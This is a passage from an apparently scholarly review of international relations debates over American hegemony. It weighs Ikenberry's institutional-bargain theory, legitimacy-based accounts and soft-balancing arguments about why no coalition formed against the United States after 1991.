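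Soviet weakness is a strong competing explanation. The economy was failing, and holding East Germany by force would have been extremely costly. The Soviet Union also won concessions from Germany, which agreed to cap its armed forces at 370,000 and provided about 15 billion marks in grants and credit, much of it for the withdrawal of Soviet troops. Institutions may have made these promises more believable, but it is hard to know how long Moscow would have held out without them. The reassurance did not last. NATO later admitted former Soviet allies and three former Soviet republics, and Russian leaders came to say the West had taken advantage of them.

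NATO's survival is better evidence for Ikenberry. If an alliance is only a temporary tool against a threat, it should weaken when the threat goes away. John Mearsheimer, a leading neorealist, warned in 1990 of a return to instability in Europe. Ikenberry's theory implies that NATO should last, because it also managed relations among its own members. The German politician Karsten Voigt said of membership that Germany had wanted to tie itself into a structure that obliged it to consider its neighbours' interests. Some Clinton administration officials likewise supported enlarging NATO more to steady Europe internally than to insure against Russia. In Asia, the United States and Japan reaffirmed their alliance in 1996 and agreed to cooperate more closely.

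The alliances' survival counts against the neorealists who expected them to decay. It counts less against Wohlforth, who, like Ikenberry, expected American allies to stay close, though for a different reason. By 1998 Ikenberry already knew that NATO had survived the Soviet collapse, so his theory explained that fact without having predicted it. He did predict that the alliances would continue to hold, and NATO has kept growing since.

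### Can rules hold a state that is strong enough to ignore them?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised *After Victory* as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central mechanism. He did not think institutions such as NATO and the WTO could effectively limit a hegemon's power, because a state strong enough to need such limits is probably strong enough to escape them.

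Glaser (2019) makes the same point about war, arguing that a powerful state cannot effectively stop itself from using force when the stakes are high enough. This is a serious problem for the theory, since that is when allies most need the protection of rules.

A case from 1971 supports the sceptics. The postwar monetary system depended on an American promise to exchange other governments' dollars for gold. When keeping the promise became too expensive, President Richard Nixon ended it without consulting the allies. The rules did not restrain the United States, although its alliances survived.

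Jervis (2002) accepts that institutions are too weak to restrain a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he says Schweller overlooks how institutions can shape what even a powerful state wants before its leaders reach that point. A government that has planned its defence with allies for decades may stop considering options that would horrify those allies. This influence is hard to detect because there is no decision to observe. It should also be weaker in a country as strong and secure as the United States than in a small one surrounded by its partners.

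Ikenberry can also reply that the bargain doesn't require perfect restraint. Allies compare American leadership with the alternatives, so an institutional tie can still be worth having if it makes bad conduct slower, more visible and more damaging to the United States itself. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory more modest. Institutions would reduce the danger from a strong state without removing it, and allies would still have to judge the intentions of whoever governed in Washington.

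### Do institutions only reflect power?

Waltz gave a simpler explanation in his 2000 article, arguing that NATO survived because the United States wanted it to, as a way to keep its hold over European foreign and military policy. On this view, the alliance is a result of American power and has little effect of its own. Gilpin had argued more generally that an order reflects the distribution of power and breaks down when that distribution shifts far enough.

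In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, Ikenberry (2018) argues that the order has many layers and was not simply imposed by the leading state. Some layers, such as the principle of state sovereignty, are much older than American power. The United States has stayed out of some agreements, including the Law of the Sea Convention, while China has joined many of the main institutions and grown rich under their rules. Rising states therefore have reasons to keep much of the order even if they dislike American leadership.

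The reply works for the rules in general but is weaker on leadership. If sovereignty and open trade can survive without American dominance, their survival is little evidence that other states will keep following the United States. The WTO also shows how much an institution can depend on its strongest member. Washington blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases. The organisation survived but lost much of its ability to settle the kind of dispute Ikenberry had used as an example.

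### Who was outside the bargain

Glaser's other main criticism is that the theory explains only relations among members of the American order. The Soviet Union was never a member, and China and Russia never fully joined, yet these have been the countries most likely to fight or balance against the United States. He also argues that NATO's unity during the Cold War came mainly from ordinary balancing against a common threat.

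Ikenberry accepts part of this. In *A World of Our Making* (2011), he says that the order was centred on the West and that its liberal logic gave way to older forms of great-power domination as the order moved into Asia, Latin America and the developing world. A Latin American government that had experienced American intervention would have had little reason to believe in strategic restraint.

East Asia is a mixed case. Ikenberry's *Power and liberal order* (2005) contrasts Europe, where the United States worked through a multilateral alliance, with East Asia, where it made separate security agreements with Japan, South Korea and others. Critics call this a "hub and spoke" system because each ally deals mainly with Washington. The Asian allies had fewer shared institutions through which to restrain the United States, yet they stayed close to it after 1991. Either bilateral ties bind well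 enough, or the need for protection mattered more than Ikenberry's theory suggests.

The states tied to the United States by alliances and shared institutions, above all Germany and Japan, did not balance against it, while China began to build up its forces. This pattern fits the prediction that institutional ties discourage balancing. John Owen, in a chapter of *America Unrivaled*, dates Chinese balancing to the early 1990s but attributes the difference to ideology. He argues that liberal elites in Europe and Japan regarded American power as friendly because they shared American aims, while China's rulers feared that the United States wanted to change their system of government. The countries with the strongest institutional ties to Washington also had the most similar politics, so the effects of institutions and ideology are hard to separate.

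### Ikenberry's own account of the crisis

In 2002 Ikenberry noted that the new Bush administration had rejected several treaties, but he still thought the order was stable, pointing out that allies had complained about American arrogance since the 1950s. By 2005, after the invasion of Iraq, he was more worried. His article that year describes two bargains between the United States and its partners. The United States gave them protection and access to its market in return for their support. It also agreed to follow rules and consult them if they accepted its leadership. The Soviet collapse had weakened both bargains, since allies needed less protection and the United States needed less help. Terrorism did not replace the old threat, because some allies felt more endangered by it than others.

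In *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry argued that unipolarity had caused a crisis of authority in the American-led order. During the Cold War the United States led one side of a divided world, and its allies could see its power as their defence. After 1991 the Western system spread across much of the world, and no equal power remained to offset America's. States that had never agreed to American leadership now had to live with it. Governments disagreed about who should run the order and on what terms, but in his view most still wanted open trade and common rules.

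Ikenberry also predicted that although unipolarity had reduced the American incentive to accept binding rules, the incentive should grow if the United States saw its lead shrinking. The lead did shrink, but the United States did not respond as the lock-in argument suggests it should. By 2018 Ikenberry himself described the country as having turned inward and become less committed to its own project. He revisited the theory in light of Iraq and China's rise in *Reflections on After victory* (2019), and in *Why American Power Endures* (2022) he still denied that the American-led order was in decline.

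One weakness of the theory is that it treats the leader as a single planner with a long view. But American voters choose a president every four years, and the benefits of restraint may arrive decades later. In the illustration, the leader gives up 6 now to gain 18 later, which is worthwhile only if it values a later gain at more than a third of the same gain now.

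## What does legitimacy add, and can power do without it?

Ikenberry's bargain keeps other states inside the American order by making them better off than they would be outside it. In Hurd's terms that is self-interest, which looks the same as a belief in legitimacy as long as everyone gains.

Legitimacy makes a difference when a country's interests conflict with the rules. Suppose a trade body rules against two members, and each would gain by ignoring the ruling. The one that belongs only for the profit will ignore it unless it expects a penalty larger than the gain. The other considers the body legitimate, so it will probably comply, though it may complain.

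This tolerance can rescue a bargain that material gains alone cannot sustain. In the earlier illustration, every fixed share gave at least one side a reason to break the agreement. A 56% share would satisfy the leader but leave the others 4 short of what they could get on their own in the later year. If they think the rules are legitimate enough to accept that loss, the leader can have its 56% and neither side has a reason to break the agreement. But if the leader takes as much as it could have seized anyway, the others may stop thinking the rules are fair and stop tolerating the loss.

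### Authority in exchange for order

The political scientist David Lake treats authority between states as a kind of contract in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). A dominant state supplies order, for instance by protecting weaker states and keeping trade routes open. In return, they comply with its rules and accept its right to make them. The dominant state also has to limit itself, because few states would sign a contract that the other party could rewrite at will. Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* describes the postwar order in similar terms, and notes that the United States had special privileges within it.

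Lake's account combines self-interest with belief. States accept the contract because they value order more than the freedom they give up. They then feel obliged to obey even some commands they dislike, and they accept that the dominant state may punish a member that refuses.

Lake measured how subordinate each country was to the United States, using indicators such as the American troops on its soil and its dependence on American trade. The more subordinate countries spent less on their own defence and were more likely to join American-led military coalitions. These findings fit the theory, but a country that hosts American troops may spend less on defence simply because the United States is paying for it. Better evidence of authority would be a state obeying even when obedience harmed it more than the order benefited it. The theory also implies that a dominant state would not keep its authority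 for long if it stopped supplying order.

### Finnemore's three limits on a unipole

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why dominant states so often fail to get their way, and answers that world politics has a social structure as well as a material one. A summary on the political science site Good Authority adds that the distribution of power is least informative about a unipolar system, because so little constrains the dominant state. A world dominated by a state like Nazi Germany would differ greatly from one dominated by a state like modern Sweden, even if both had the same lead.

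The first of her three mechanisms is legitimation. Like Ikenberry, she thinks a leader can use its power more easily if other states accept it willingly. But only those states can grant this approval, so a unipole that seeks it gives them some say over what it does. In the Gulf War of 1991, for example, the United States obtained the UN Security Council's authority to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and other governments paid more than $50 billion of the roughly $61 billion the war cost. In return, the United States limited the war to aims they could accept. President George H. W. Bush later gave the UN mandate as one of his reasons for not occupying Iraq.

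Her second mechanism is institutionalization. States commonly make power acceptable by exercising it through bodies with their own laws, officials and procedures, which make it look rightful because they seem independent of the strongest states. Some of that independence has to be real, so these bodies can refuse what the strongest states want. The United States helped design the Security Council in 1945, and the design also gave vetoes to the Soviet Union and China. When NATO wanted to bomb Serbia in 1999 to stop abuses in Kosovo, Russia and China opposed it. NATO went ahead without a resolution, but the lack of Council approval made the war harder to justify, and NATO officials defended it with legal arguments that most governments doubted.

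The third is hypocrisy. A state that justifies its power by general principles will sometimes break them, because no principle suits its interests every time. The United States, for example, pressed several states to give up their nuclear ambitions, but it tacitly accepted Israel's weapons and made a deal that recognised India's right to civilian nuclear energy, although India had built a bomb. Finnemore thinks a little hypocrisy is useful, since it lets a government keep an ideal and still make exceptions. She adds that ideals can have lasting political effects even when the state professing them ignores them, as American talk of democracy and human rights did for decades. But unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy of the state's power.

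### What exposure changes

Henry Farrell and Finnemore returned to hypocrisy in a *Foreign Affairs* article, reprinted in full in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell 2013). They argued that other states had let American double standards pass because those states benefited from the order and feared retaliation. Rivals such as China and Russia did complain, but their own conduct made them unconvincing critics.

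Leaks by the army private Chelsea Manning and the former intelligence analyst Edward Snowden made this harder. Farrell and Finnemore thought the leaks contained little that experts had not already suspected. They mattered because they supplied documents, and a government may have to respond to proof even if it could ignore a rumour. Chinese officials, for example, knew that the United States was hacking Chinese networks while complaining about Chinese hacking, but they avoided saying so openly to protect the relationship. After Snowden's disclosures their silence would have looked weak, so a defence ministry spokesperson accused the United States of hypocrisy. Farrell and Finnemore wrote that Washington had to give up its campaign to shame China over hacking.

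Farrell and Finnemore predicted that the American distinction between spying for security and stealing for profit would probably persuade nobody, but China later accepted it, at least on paper. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. Exposure embarrassed the United States and delayed it, but it could still press its case.

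They also considered what would happen if the United States dropped the high-minded language and admitted to pursuing its own interests. Leaks would then do less harm, because they would no longer expose hypocrisy. But the United States would also give up its claim to be a rightful leader. Other states would conclude that Washington no longer cared about the order it led, and they would start to defend their own narrow interests too.

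### Brooks and Wohlforth's reply

In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth made the fullest case that scholars exaggerate these limits. The *Cambridge Review of International Affairs* later published a symposium on the book. Simms's *Introduction* (2011) highlighted the book's claim that the United States could push to revise the international system, even unilaterally, without undermining the legitimacy of its role.

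Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism*, call it undeniable that a dominant state needs legitimacy. They dispute how easily such a state loses it, arguing mainly against constructivists, scholars who emphasise the role of shared ideas in world politics.

Some of these scholars see a structural constraint. They argue that the basic norms of international society include a balance among the great powers, so a unipole is illegitimate however it behaves. On this view, the United States was presumed legitimate during the Cold War because it was balancing the Soviet Union, and it lost that presumption when it no longer had an equal. More of them see a conditional constraint, under which the unipole loses legitimacy only by breaking the rules. Others may then refuse to help with one disputed policy, or they may begin to question its leadership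 as a whole.

The Security Council's record counts against the structural version. Erik Voeten, a contributor to the symposium, reports that the Council passed only two resolutions binding all UN members under Chapter VII of the Charter between 1977 and the start of the Gulf War, but 304 from 1990 to 2004. The United States often used these later resolutions to change situations in its favour. States that thought American primacy illegitimate in itself would hardly have agreed to so many. But Voeten attributes much of this success to inducements such as World Bank loans, and to the American ability to act without the Council if it refused. The votes therefore show that a unipole could get approval, but are weaker evidence that anyone believed in its right to lead.

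Brooks and Wohlforth dispute the conditional version, arguing that the link between breaking a rule and losing legitimacy is weak. Governments often tolerate a breach that looks like an exception. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, accepted that a state might occasionally have to use force preventively but objected to making this a standing American policy. Other experienced officials feared that less reputable governments would claim the same right. American officials mostly described the Kosovo war as a response to an emergency. The legal scholar Michael Byers has argued that a state which openly breaks a rule in an emergency, without inventing a legal excuse, may even strengthen the rule.

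A state can also make a new rule by breaking an old one, since the world has no legislature. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf next to American territorial waters. The claim violated the international law of the time, but other coastal states quickly made similar claims, and within about five years the new right had become customary law. After 1830 Britain spent decades using its power to build a legal regime against the slave trade. A dominant state has an advantage in contests over new rules because it can usually manage without any rule better than other states can.

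Some rules start with more legitimacy than others. States follow rules on trade and communications every day, and repetition turns compliance into habit. Wars are rare and each is different, so the rules on using force are less settled. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that legitimacy is likely to be a weaker constraint in security than in economics. By the same reasoning, a government that repeatedly overrode trade rules would be breaking the rules that other states are most likely to take for granted.

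They add that a unipole can limit the damage by consulting its allies, connecting a new rule to accepted ones, offering others the same rights, and providing benefits elsewhere. The Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led programme for intercepting weapons of mass destruction in transit, did several of these things. Under a related treaty, the United States and Liberia may each stop and search the other's ships on the high seas if they suspect them of carrying such weapons. Liberia had no navy, but it had the world's second-largest shipping registry. The practical gain therefore went to the United States, but giving Liberia the same formal right made the new rule easier to accept.

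One of their examples, Security Council Resolution 1373, is weaker than they suggest. They say the resolution, passed after the attacks of September 2001, endorsed a new rule allowing force against states that harbour terrorists. It ordered states to deny terrorists money and safe haven and reaffirmed the right of self-defence, but it did not spell out such a rule. Still, few governments objected to the invasion of Afghanistan, so the United States won some acceptance for a broader idea of self-defence.

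Their verdict on 2001 to 2006 is mixed. They find that lost legitimacy helps explain some added burdens and missed gains for the United States, but they find at least as much support for the claim that the country could use its power to keep or reshape its legitimacy. They consider the 2003 Iraq war a poor test because many things besides the lack of approval made it unpopular.

This reply rebuts the idea that every breach carries a heavy penalty, but it is less convincing as an answer to Finnemore. Truman's claim spread because many coastal states stood to gain from it, and a rule that favoured only the United States would have been harder to establish. Brooks and Wohlforth recommend methods such as consultation and equal rights, which also give other states some influence, as Finnemore says a unipole must. They show that a unipole can break rules with only a modest penalty if it works for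 acceptance afterwards. When the United States opposed the International Criminal Court while supporting war crimes tribunals for other countries' citizens, the court's supporters used the inconsistency against it, and American power did not help much.

### Why would others agree to entrench the lead?

Brooks and Wohlforth also concluded that because so little constrained the United States, it had a rare opportunity to redesign international institutions. Voeten accepted their account of American strength and the absence of balancing, but asked why other states would go along.

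In Ikenberry's theory, other states accept the leader's rules because the leader accepts limits in return. Brooks and Wohlforth say that institutions hardly limit the United States. Voeten replied that, if so, other states gain no protection from American power by accepting rules that prolong it. In his view, they would have to be "delusional" to accept the rules for that reason.

Other states also needed American help less than they had in 1945. European states could support the International Criminal Court without it. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, governments in the region created the Chiang Mai Initiative to depend less on the International Monetary Fund. Voeten argues that unipolarity freed other states as well as the United States, since they no longer had to consider how each decision would affect a worldwide contest.

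The United States could still offer other states something in return for their support. Voeten thinks this works for a single vote, such as persuading China or Russia not to veto an intervention in Haiti. A permanent regime on nuclear proliferation would constrain them for decades, so they would want far more in return.

The World Trade Organization is the main exception, and Voeten calls it the only major global institutional reform since the Cold War. He suggests some countries preferred it because it promised relief from Section 301, an American law that let Washington impose trade sanctions unilaterally. The United States got many of the rules it wanted by accepting a limit on itself, the exchange Ikenberry describes.

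In their response to the symposium, Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that their analysis did not fully support their advice. They had shown that scholars exaggerated some obstacles to reform, but not that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. However, they thought Voeten had assumed that lock-in was the main reason for building institutions and the main thing other states would fear. They had searched the literature and found no good evidence of how strong lock-in is.

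A government might accept an American plan against nuclear proliferation because it is worried about proliferation and knows that no plan will work without the United States. States that rely on American protection or markets might compromise without any explicit threat or payment. A rising power such as China could refuse and wait, but it should not expect to dictate terms later, since it would probably have to bargain among several strong states with no clear leader.

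The answer partly defends their position, since states with a common problem can agree on rules even if the rules do not bind the strongest of them. But it does not explain why other states would accept rules whose main effect is to preserve the American advantage. If lock-in is weak, other states have less to fear from such rules, but the United States also gains less, because the rules would not protect it for long after its lead shrank. If lock-in is strong, Voeten's objection still applies in full.

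Another contributor, Simon Bromley, largely agreed with Brooks and Wohlforth about legitimacy but asked what American primacy was useful for. He pointed out that the United States, the European Union, China, India and Japan could each block joint management of the world economy. His doubt gained support in 2015, when China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and Britain, Germany and France joined it, although Washington had urged its allies to stay out.

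### What would change their minds

Brooks and Wohlforth would have to revise their view if the United States broke a rule skilfully, consulting other states and giving them benefits, and still lost their cooperation in unrelated fields despite keeping its material lead. They already expect a clumsy or disastrous policy to reduce cooperation, so that result would not be enough. They would also be wrong if other states resisted a policy that those states liked merely because the United States had adopted it alone.

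Finnemore's argument would be weakened if a unipole broke rules openly and often, made no effort to justify itself, and still got the same help as before without offering more rewards or using more coercion. Compliance alone would not be enough evidence, so one would have to know what the unipole did to secure it. Lake's theory would be weakened if states kept accepting American commands long after the United States had stopped providing order.

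Voeten would need to see other states agree to a lasting institution that entrenched the American advantage, with no limit on the United States and no large payment to them. Agreement on a shared danger would not be enough, because he already allows for reforms that every state likes.

The best test of whether approval itself matters would compare two similar policies, only one of which had it. NATO's air campaigns over Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011 come fairly close. The Security Council authorised only the Libya campaign, yet fewer than half of NATO's members took part in it, while most contributed aircraft to the Kosovo campaign. That favours Brooks and Wohlforth's view that the substance of a policy matters more than the procedure. But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside NATO, sent aircraft to Libya after the Arab League called for a no-fly zone, and regional approval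 probably made it easier for them to join.

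## Why did no coalition form against the United States after 1991?

Wohlforth and Ikenberry both expected the other major powers not to unite against the United States, so the absence of a coalition can't show which of them was right. An observation favours one theory over another only if the first theory made it more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wohlforth's and Ikenberry's theories each gave a 90% chance of no coalition by 2005 and Waltz's gave 30%, though Waltz would object that he never named a date. The absence of a coalition by 2005 would then favour each of the first two theories over Waltz's by three to one, but leave the odds between them unchanged.

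To get further, one has to ask why particular governments held back, and whether what they did instead was a milder kind of balancing.

### Cost, threat and reassurance

Wohlforth's explanation is that balancing would have demanded too much of other states and was unlikely to work. Another comes from Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which argues that states balance against threats and not simply against power. How threatening a state looks depends on its total power, its distance, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This "balance of threat" theory explains why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War although the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower. It was closer to many of them, had an army suited to invasion, and seemed more hostile. After 1991 the United States was further ahead than ever, but it was still an ocean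 away from the other major powers and wasn't trying to take their land.

The political scientist T. V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), gives more reasons why the second-ranking powers did not fear conquest. Several had nuclear weapons. As far as Paul could find, the United States had given no material support to separatists in China, India or Russia. Both superpowers had also learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan that a foreign army cannot hold even a small country for long if its people resist.

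Layne objects that balance of threat hardly differs from balance of power, because three of Walt's four ingredients are closely tied to military strength. He adds that judging a state by its intentions is riskier when it is the only great power, because a government that misreads it has no other great power to turn to for help. In his view, governments should therefore judge a unipole by what it could do, not by what it seems to want. This is sensible advice, but most governments did not follow it, and Layne admits that he and Waltz were wrong to expect new great powers to emerge quickly as counterweights.

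Ikenberry's explanation overlaps with Walt's, since institutions are one way to make a strong state look less dangerous. Walt thinks geographic distance and a record of leaving other great powers' territory alone may be enough to reassure other states, while Ikenberry thinks they also need rules and regular access to American decisions. Reassurance was only part of Ikenberry's explanation, however. *Strategic Reactions to American Preeminence* (Ikenberry 2003), a paper for the US government's National Intelligence Council, argues that a coalition was unlikely both because nobody could assemble one strong enough and because American power was not threatening enough to provoke one.

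Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander accept only the second reason. In *Waiting for Balancing* (2005), they argue that the other major powers had the means to form a serious coalition but no motive. They contend that American strategy after the attacks of September 2001 threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups, which alone had reason to balance, and that most countries either shared American aims or had no direct stake. If that is correct, the size of the American lead mattered less than Wohlforth thought, and a unipole that began to threaten large states could meet resistance even if its lead had not shrunk.

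### The claim of soft balancing

Some scholars thought that balancing had begun and that their colleagues were looking for the wrong signs. The journal *International Security* published both sides of the argument in its Summer 2005 issue.

In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Robert Pape (2005) argued that major powers were already in the early stages of balancing. They were using international institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American policies, without directly challenging American military dominance. One of his examples was Turkey's refusal in March 2003 to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. He warned that this could grow into "hard" balancing, with arms and alliances, if the Bush administration kept acting aggressively and alone.

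Paul expected soft balancing under three conditions. The leader's behaviour worries other powers but does not endanger their sovereignty. The leader supplies things they cannot easily replace, such as security and a large market. And the leader cannot easily punish them, because their opposition is indirect and not military.

Paul's first case is Kosovo. Russia and China feared that NATO was setting a precedent for intervention in their own restless regions, such as Chechnya and Xinjiang. They denied NATO the Security Council's approval, and on 26 March 1999, two days after the bombing started, they proposed a resolution to stop it. The resolution failed by twelve votes to three. Russia suspended its cooperation agreements with NATO and withdrew its military mission from Brussels. Russia could not stop the war, but it helped persuade the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's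 terms, and later sent about 3,600 soldiers to the peacekeeping force. Paul concludes that soft balancing can influence a settlement even if it fails to prevent an intervention.

His second case is Iraq. On 5 March 2003 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and Russia declared that they would not allow a resolution authorising force to pass. France and Germany had also held up NATO preparations to defend Turkey because they thought the preparations would make war look inevitable, but they later gave way. The invasion went ahead that March.

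Weaker states used such methods long before 1991. Friedman and Long (2015), in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, describe how Latin American governments responded to frequent American interventions between 1898 and 1936 by promoting international norms against them. At a conference in Buenos Aires in 1936, the United States accepted the principle of non-intervention without reservation. These governments could not have matched American arms, and they had more reason to fear the United States than France did in 2003, since American troops had occupied several countries in the region. The world then had several great powers, so the method does not depend on unipolarity.

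### Balancing or bargaining?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, reply that other states also obstructed American policy throughout the Cold War. In the decade after 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the US Treasury to undermine the dollar-based monetary system, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. Nobody took these disputes for the start of an anti-American coalition, because the Soviet Union was a clear example of a real rival.

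Brooks and Wohlforth list four ordinary motives a government may have for obstructing the United States: it wants money, it is dealing with a problem in its own region, it sincerely thinks an American policy is mistaken, or it is trying to win an election. Lieber and Alexander likewise find that the behaviour called soft balancing looks the same as normal diplomatic friction.

To judge motive, both sides therefore need to ask whether a state would have done the same thing if it had no wish to check American power. Russia's arms sales to China and India, for example, shifted some military strength away from the United States, and leaders in Moscow and Beijing often praised a "multipolar" world. But in 2001 only a tenth of Russian defence firms received orders from their own government, and exports kept many of the others in business. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Russia would have been just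 as eager to sell if the United States had cut its military spending by two thirds overnight.

Because motives are hard to see, they suggest two signs of real balancing. The policy must be likely to limit American power in practice, and the government must be willing to give up something else it values. Speeches are weak evidence, because a French president can call for a multipolar world while giving up almost nothing, and may do so to please voters or to get a better deal from Washington.

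They also apply these standards to Iraq. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, trailed in the polls in the summer of 2002 and needed to win back left-wing voters. Turkey's government wanted to admit the American troops, but the motion fell three votes short in parliament because nineteen members abstained. Russia had a Lukoil oil contract worth some $12 billion and about $8 billion in Iraqi debts to protect. France at first discussed contributing 15,000 soldiers to an invasion, which makes little sense if its main aim was to contain the United States. When France learned in January 2003 that the war would happen whatever the weapons inspectors found, it urged Washington not to seek a second resolution and offered to voice disapproval but otherwise stand aside. The Bush administration declined because Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, needed the vote for domestic reasons.

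The details of Brooks and Wohlforth's cases are persuasive, but they go too far in concluding that soft balancing played no discernible role in any of them. By their own account, reliable inside information was scarce, and French policy had several motives that are hard to weigh against one another.

Part of the argument also depends on how Brooks and Wohlforth define soft balancing. They count an action only if the state fears a direct threat to its own security from American power. Paul says the major powers had no such fear, and that they chose soft methods for this reason. He calls these methods "low-cost diplomatic strategies", so a rule that balancing must involve a real sacrifice excludes most of what he describes. Brooks and Wohlforth easily win the argument on their narrow definition, but on Paul's, some soft balancing probably did occur, though it was weak and difficult to distinguish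 from hard bargaining over a single war.

If France was bargaining over Iraq, its opposition to the United States should have faded once the issue passed, but if it was balancing, that opposition should have spread to other subjects and become more organised. By 2005 France and Germany were already repairing relations with the Bush administration, which fits bargaining better.

### European defence as a test case

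The European Union's defence plans are a harder case for Brooks and Wohlforth because they involved military forces, not only votes. From about 1999, EU members planned a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops, and they later added "battle groups" of 1,500 for more intense operations. Some European politicians said that such forces would give Europe an independent voice, and several American scholars saw the plans as soft balancing.

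European governments would have had a strong reason to build these forces even without any wish to check American power. The Balkan wars had shown how little they could do alone, and they doubted that the United States would deal with the next such crisis for them. Nicole Gnesotto, who directed the EU's security research institute, said Europeans had to organise themselves because American involvement in crises not vital to America "was no longer guaranteed". Britain, whose support was among the most important, wanted stronger European forces mainly to keep the Atlantic alliance healthy.

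The design of the forces supports the same answer. They were pools of national units, not a standing army, and they suited peacekeeping and small interventions. An earlier EU report had found more than forty technological gaps in the larger force. Money spent filling those gaps could not go to advanced weapons that might have rivalled American ones. Europeans were also not paying much for independence, since their total defence spending fell steadily while their leaders talked more about defence.

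Layne calls another possible motive leash-slipping. A state may build up its forces to gain more freedom in foreign policy even though it does not expect the leader to attack. Some Europeans certainly wanted this, though it would explain their speeches better than their military budgets. Whether leash-slipping counts as balancing again depends on the definition, but the test of motive gives it some weight, since a government has less need to seek such freedom if no other state is strong enough to constrain it.

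The case also shows that other states can arm in response to American weakness or withdrawal as well as American overreach. When the United States does less abroad, Europeans should arm more slowly if they fear American domination and faster if they fear abandonment. Brooks and Wohlforth predicted that a sudden American withdrawal would give other powers much stronger incentives to build up their forces.

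### Balancing in other times and at sea

Most of what scholars believed about balancing came from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) contains eight new case studies from other places and periods. Two are about Rome, and the others cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The book examines whether states usually balance against a would-be hegemon, and whether a balance among several powers is therefore the normal condition. It compares these claims with the rival idea that dominance by one state is normal, and also checks them against a larger dataset covering most of known international history.

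Kaufman and colleagues conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power fails outside Europe. The state of Qin had conquered all its rivals in China by 221 BCE, although they had often allied against it. Around 200 BCE several Greek states feared stronger neighbours in the eastern Mediterranean more than distant Rome. They asked Rome for help, and Rome ended up ruling them. A similar focus on nearer threats may explain why many European and Asian governments after 1991 worried more about an American departure than about American strength.

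These cases make the lack of a coalition after 1991 less surprising, but they don't favour one explanation. China's rivals failed to hold their alliances together, which fits Wohlforth's account of how hard it is to coordinate. But Korea and Vietnam lived beside a much stronger China for long periods under shared rules of rank and tribute, which looks more like legitimacy. Wohlforth was also one of the book's three editors, so he had a stake in the result. Most of the dominant states in the book could invade their neighbours by land, so they are only loosely comparable to the United States.

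Jack Levy and William Thompson studied a closer parallel in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). They compared the alliances that great powers formed over five centuries against Europe's leading land power and against the world's leading sea power. The great powers often allied against a very strong land power but much less often against the leading sea power, and the further ahead the sea power was, the fewer and smaller the alliances against it were. Sea powers mostly want access to markets, and their navies cannot occupy a large country. In an earlier passage that Layne quotes, Levy argued that offshore powers have less ability and less reason to impose their will on major continental states.

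If the pattern holds, a maritime unipole should expect little balancing however it behaves towards the other great powers. Explaining why no coalition formed after 1991 would then require neither a special threshold of power nor special institutions. But the pattern has exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all ended up fighting Britain. It may also fit the United States less well, because the United States is less purely maritime than Britain was. It keeps troops in Europe and Asia in peacetime, and in 2001 it overthrew the government of landlocked Afghanistan. States within reach of American ground forces may see it more as earlier states saw land powers.

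### What allies gained when the Soviet threat ended

Voeten, in the symposium that Simms introduced, proposes asking whether a state would have behaved differently if the world had still had two superpowers. Asking only whether the state meant to check American power can miss the freedom that unipolarity gave to American allies.

He compares two German chancellors. In 1983 Helmut Kohl backed the deployment of American Pershing II nuclear missiles in West Germany, although a large majority of Germans, and most of his own supporters, wanted to postpone it. In 2002 Gerhard Schröder also faced voters who disliked an American policy, and he campaigned against it. Neither man was trying to check American power. But Kohl had to consider how a refusal would affect the contest with the Soviet Union, while Schröder faced no such contest.

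The comparison has weaknesses, and Voeten calls his examples only illustrative. The missiles were part of West Germany's own defence, whereas Iraq was a distant war of choice. Vietnam may be a better match for Iraq, and West Germany sent no combat troops there either, even with Soviet divisions across the border. But it publicly supported the American war, so the Soviet threat may have done more to discourage open criticism than to secure troops.

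European defence plans look different under Voeten's question. During the Cold War, a separate European command might have made the West look divided to a dangerous enemy. After 1991 that risk was much smaller, and American protection in lesser crises was less certain. Unipolarity therefore encouraged the plans, even though few governments meant them as a check on Washington. Each capability Europe acquires also outlasts the motive for building it and makes Europe depend a little less on the United States.

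Other states' freedom sometimes served American interests. Poland sent soldiers to Iraq in 2003, which it could not have done as a member of the Soviet bloc. But this freedom generally made support less automatic, so the United States had to win it one issue at a time.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The explanations begin to disagree once the United States loses either its large lead or its reputation for restraint but keeps the other.

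| Explanation for the absence of balancing | Restraint falls, but the lead remains | The lead shrinks, but the institutions remain |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing costs too much | Complaints, but little change in arms or alliances | Balancing becomes more likely as the chance of success rises |
| The leader seems tolerable | More balancing, mainly by states that feel threatened | Little change if its intentions still seem tolerable |
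| Institutions reassure | Members resist more and loosen their ties | Members stay close despite having other options |

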